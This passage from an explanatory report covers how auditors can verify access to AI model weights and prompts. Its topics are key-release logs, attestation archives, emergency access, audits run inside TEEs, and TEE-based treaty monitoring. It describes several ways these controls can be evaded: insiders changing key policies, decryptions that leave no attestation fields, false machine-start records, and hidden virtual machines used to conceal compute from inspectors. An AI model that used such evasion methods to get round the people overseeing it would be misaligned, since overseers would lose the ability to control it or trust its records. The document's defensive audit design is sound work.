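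All of this depends on whoever builds the device. Ryan suggests an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a later design that divides the key among several trustees, who use their shares only if the request is in the log.

### An example with 200 starts and 201 releases

Suppose a company protects a model's weights with a module like this. In September, its server-management system records 200 inference machine starts, while the module records 201 key releases. The auditor needs a way to match the two lists. AWS, for example, logs the identifier of the enclave that requested a key and the hash of its software image.

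The auditor uses such identifiers to pair 200 releases with the 200 starts, and all 200 releases went to the approved measurement. The remaining release, at 02:14 on 9 September, went to a different measurement and matches no recorded start.

The auditor can conclude that the record of machine starts is incomplete, because a machine missing from it requested the key. Either the module's rules allowed the unapproved measurement at 02:14 or somebody bypassed them, so the auditor should next ask for the history of the rules. From 02:14, the software on the unknown machine could decrypt the weights, but the log doesn't show whether anyone copied them. If the company can produce a program with that measurement, a reviewer can check what it could do. The result would be reassuring if the program is a test version of the loader that sends nothing out, but not if it writes the weights to a disk.

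Comparing only the totals would not reliably expose the rogue release. If one of the 200 machines had crashed before requesting the key, both lists would have had 200 entries.

A mismatch may be harmless if it is an extra release to the approved measurement, since a machine might request the key again after losing the first reply. AWS encrypts its reply to an attested request with the machine's public key, so an eavesdropper can't use the reply. A release with no measurement is more worrying. According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, a log entry has attestation fields only if the request included an attestation. If an administrator decrypts the key directly, the log entry will therefore lack those fields, and an auditor who searches only for wrong measurements will miss it.

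### What a perfect match can still hide

A perfect match shows that only approved software received the key, but that software may have a flaw. The intruder at NEAR AI took over a program that was already running inside the TEE. If the server had obtained its keys from a logged module, that day's key log would have looked normal.

The log also can't show the use of a key that somebody copied before it was put in the module, so an auditor should ask when and where the company created the key, and whether the weights ever existed unencrypted. Matching key releases to recorded machine starts may catch a thief who uses a stolen attestation key, because the log would show a release to a machine with no recorded start. It won't catch a thief who can also add a false start to the company's records.

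The log may also be too coarse. If several programs share one launch attestation, as on Confidential AI's machines, an entry that records only that attestation's measurement wouldn't show which program received the key.

The rules for releasing the key are the easiest part to overlook. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) warns that an insider can use their own account's rights to the key without changing the attested software, so every check by customers still passes. One defence is to build a hash of the key's policy into the attested software, which then refuses to use the key if the policy has changed. But the insider could change the policy after that check succeeds.

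The company can block this by adding a rule that forbids everyone, itself included, from changing the policy. That makes updates and repairs difficult, and Trail of Bits notes that a key's owner can still ask AWS support to restore the default policy. A public log of policy changes would at least reveal such a change to customers, but Trail of Bits knew of no such log that outsiders could verify. On AWS, an outsider therefore has to trust the company's account of its key policy and AWS's handling of support requests.

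### Keeping attestations for later

The auditor in the example arrives weeks after the event, when the machines may no longer exist. Checking which software they ran requires the old attestations, which many systems don't keep. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) explains that Keylime, an open-source attestation system, normally overwrites each attestation record after checking it. The article proposes keeping the records so that anyone with access can repeat the check later.

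The attestations are useless without two other archives. One is the list of software the company approved at the time. If the company could edit September's list in October, it could add the unapproved measurement and make the rogue release look legitimate. Red Hat therefore wants the signatures on each version of the list recorded in a public transparency log. The other archive records which signing key belonged to which machine, because the security chips that Keylime uses sign attestations with a secondary key that doesn't identify the chip. Everyone still has to trust the server that registers these keys.

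The company can store the attestations itself, because it can't alter one without invalidating the chip's signature. It could try to replace an embarrassing record with a copy of an older one, but the copy would repeat an old nonce, and its reading from the chip's timer would be out of sequence. Deleting a record would leave a gap. If machines are supposed to attest every ten minutes, an auditor should assume that anything could have been running during an hour without records.

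Archives also help when researchers later discover a flaw. An auditor can search them for the first and last days any machine ran the vulnerable version, and so work out whose prompts were at risk. When Red Hat published the article, developers were still building this feature for Keylime and planned to offer it as an experimental option.

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, archived attestations could have shown outsiders which software OpenAI's machines loaded in the first days of September and whether that software allowed connections to stored user data, provided the measurements covered the relevant settings.

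### Emergency access that the customer can see

Engineers sometimes need to look inside a failing system to end an outage. A company can allow this emergency access but make it depend on a key release that the customer learns about.

Google's Key Access Justifications service is for customers who keep their encryption keys outside Google. Each request for a key comes with a reason, and the customer's own automated policy approves or refuses the request, according to Google Cloud. The reasons Google Cloud lists include checking whether a suspected outage affects the customer and recovering from system failures. According to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*, the log entry includes the reason and whether the service enforced the customer's policy.

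Google claims that it can't decrypt stored data without the customer's permission. The claim covers only stored data, so an engineer might still reach data that a running program has already decrypted. The customer also has to take Google's word for why it is asking to decrypt data, although Google promises to protect the integrity of the stated reason. A customer who refuses every emergency request gets the strongest protection but may wait longer for a repair.

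An AI company could combine this with attestation by preparing a debugging program in advance, with its own published measurement. The module would release the key to that program only after two engineers had signed the request and the request had appeared in the customer's copy of the log. The program would record what the engineers did and erase the key after, say, an hour. The time limit has to be part of the measured program, because the module can't take back a key it has released.

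If the company had used such a procedure on 9 September, the customer would have received an entry shortly before 02:14 listing the fault, both engineers' names and the debugging program's measurement. An explanation that the company writes after the auditor asks is much weaker evidence, even if it is true.

### When the log becomes the target

All these records are attractive to intruders. *Data Station* (2023), a design for organisations that want to compute on each other's data, encrypts its audit log because a readable one would show an intruder who had run which functions on which data. It encrypts each entry with the key of the user whose request produced it. Encrypting the entry for every owner of the data involved would be slow, because one computation may use many datasets.

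Logs that contain the prompts themselves are much more dangerous. For example, an outsider downloaded samples that Together AI had stored. Attestation archives also need protection because they list the software on every machine, and an intruder could search them for machines with known flaws.

### Testing a model without seeing it

An outside auditor who receives the weights or customers' conversations is one more party who could leak them. The auditor may have secrets too, since a company that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into. After the auditor and a regulator have agreed on the test code and questions, the protocol works as follows:

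1. A TEE starts from a published software image, creates a key pair, and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
2. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents the model and the test code from tampering with the rest of the system.
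4. The test code produces a single overall result. The TEE signs a statement that links this result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE compares the hash of the loaded model with the audited one and stops if they differ. Each response comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

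Because only one result leaves the TEE, even a dishonest auditor can extract very little. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits. A million such audits could reveal 1.25 MB, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB. The model could still leak through ordinary use in step 5, since customers can try to imitate it from its responses.

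Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic responses. The summary score measures how closely the model's summary matches the meaning of a reference summary.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Summary score | Toxic responses |
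|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| GPU without protection, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

The enclave made little difference to the scores. The three CPU set-ups ran the same compressed model, and their accuracy varied by four percentage points, about as much as chance would produce with 500 questions. The GPU scored higher mainly because it ran the uncompressed model and could take in more text at once.

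The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of CPU cores without one and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the GPU comparison as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the four-core CPU without an enclave. A test that needs a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

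Most of this overhead comes from using a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with confidential computing to reduce it to perhaps fivefold. That estimate looks cautious for a small model, because *Confidential LLM Inference* measured slowdowns of less than 10% on a protected H100. Nobody has shown that the protocol works for a frontier model spread over many GPUs.

A more serious objection is that the protocol allows a company to audit a compressed model and offer customers the original, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the original. The attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, and in the prototype's results their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points.

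The company and the auditor also have to trust the maker of the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so each reader can choose which attestation to believe. That makes a false result easier to detect, but it increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose the weights and the questions.

### Letting an auditor check access

*Attestable Audits* tests a model's behaviour, but a similar arrangement could check access records. An approved program inside a TEE could read the key log and the machine records, compare them, and release only the number of mismatches. The auditor would see customers' names only if a mismatch needed investigation. The program can't detect an entry that the company never supplied, so someone other than the company should supply the records where possible.

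| Record | Best source | What it helps the auditor establish |
|---|---|---|
| Key releases | The key module or its operator, with a signature | Which machines could decrypt the data |
| History of the key's policy | The key service | Who could have approved another machine |
| Machine starts | The cloud host's billing records | Whether the company ran machines it didn't declare |
| Old attestations | The company, since the chip's signature protects them | Which software each machine loaded |
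| Approved programs | The company, checked against the measurements | What that software could do with the data |
| Emergency sessions | The customer's copy of the log | Whether the company gave notice at the time |

A company's promise to admit outside auditors gives little assurance about access to weights or prompts unless it covers these records. An auditor who receives only the company's written policies can judge only whether they are sensible. One who can also choose which dates to examine and request test reads can check for missing entries, which a standard SOC 2 audit isn't guaranteed to find. An auditor who works inside the company with a staff account can see still more but is also an insider, so the log should record the auditor's own reads.

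### Monitoring AI without reading prompts

Governments might one day want to check that AI companies are following rules or a treaty, which could require looking at how people use the models. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that TEEs could make such checks possible without mass surveillance. She wrote the essay as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and notes that it doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.

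In Gloria Z's proposal, monitors check the software that handles prompts rather than reading the prompts. The approved software would have to pass every prompt through safety filters and add a summary of its work to a tamper-evident log. An inspector would review the code and request attestations from the machines, much as a customer's client software already does. Gloria Z thinks this is commercially realistic because companies such as Apple and Google already build confidential services to attract customers. Inspectors could use much of the same machinery, so companies wouldn't need a separate system for them.

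Gloria Z notes that in a treaty, the party under inspection may be a state that owns the data centre, so the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their guarantees become a central concern. A state might also press a chip maker to certify fake processors, and she considers dependence on the maker's keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. She hopes that openly published chip designs will make the hardware easier to inspect, but manufacturing would remain hard to check. Companies also have little commercial reason to defend their services against attackers as powerful as states.

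An attestation also covers only one virtual machine, so an operator could show inspectors a compliant one and start a second on the same hardware without any monitoring. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The 100 hidden GPUs could do 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, they would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

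Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring electricity use and network traffic, or by repeating randomly chosen jobs to check whether the company had exaggerated how much computing those jobs needed. Gloria Z says that no settled design yet limits the hidden share of computing tightly enough. A key log would help with a model that the company encrypted from the start, because an undeclared machine could not run that model without a recorded release of the key, but it would not reveal a model that the company had trained in secret and never placed under the logged key.
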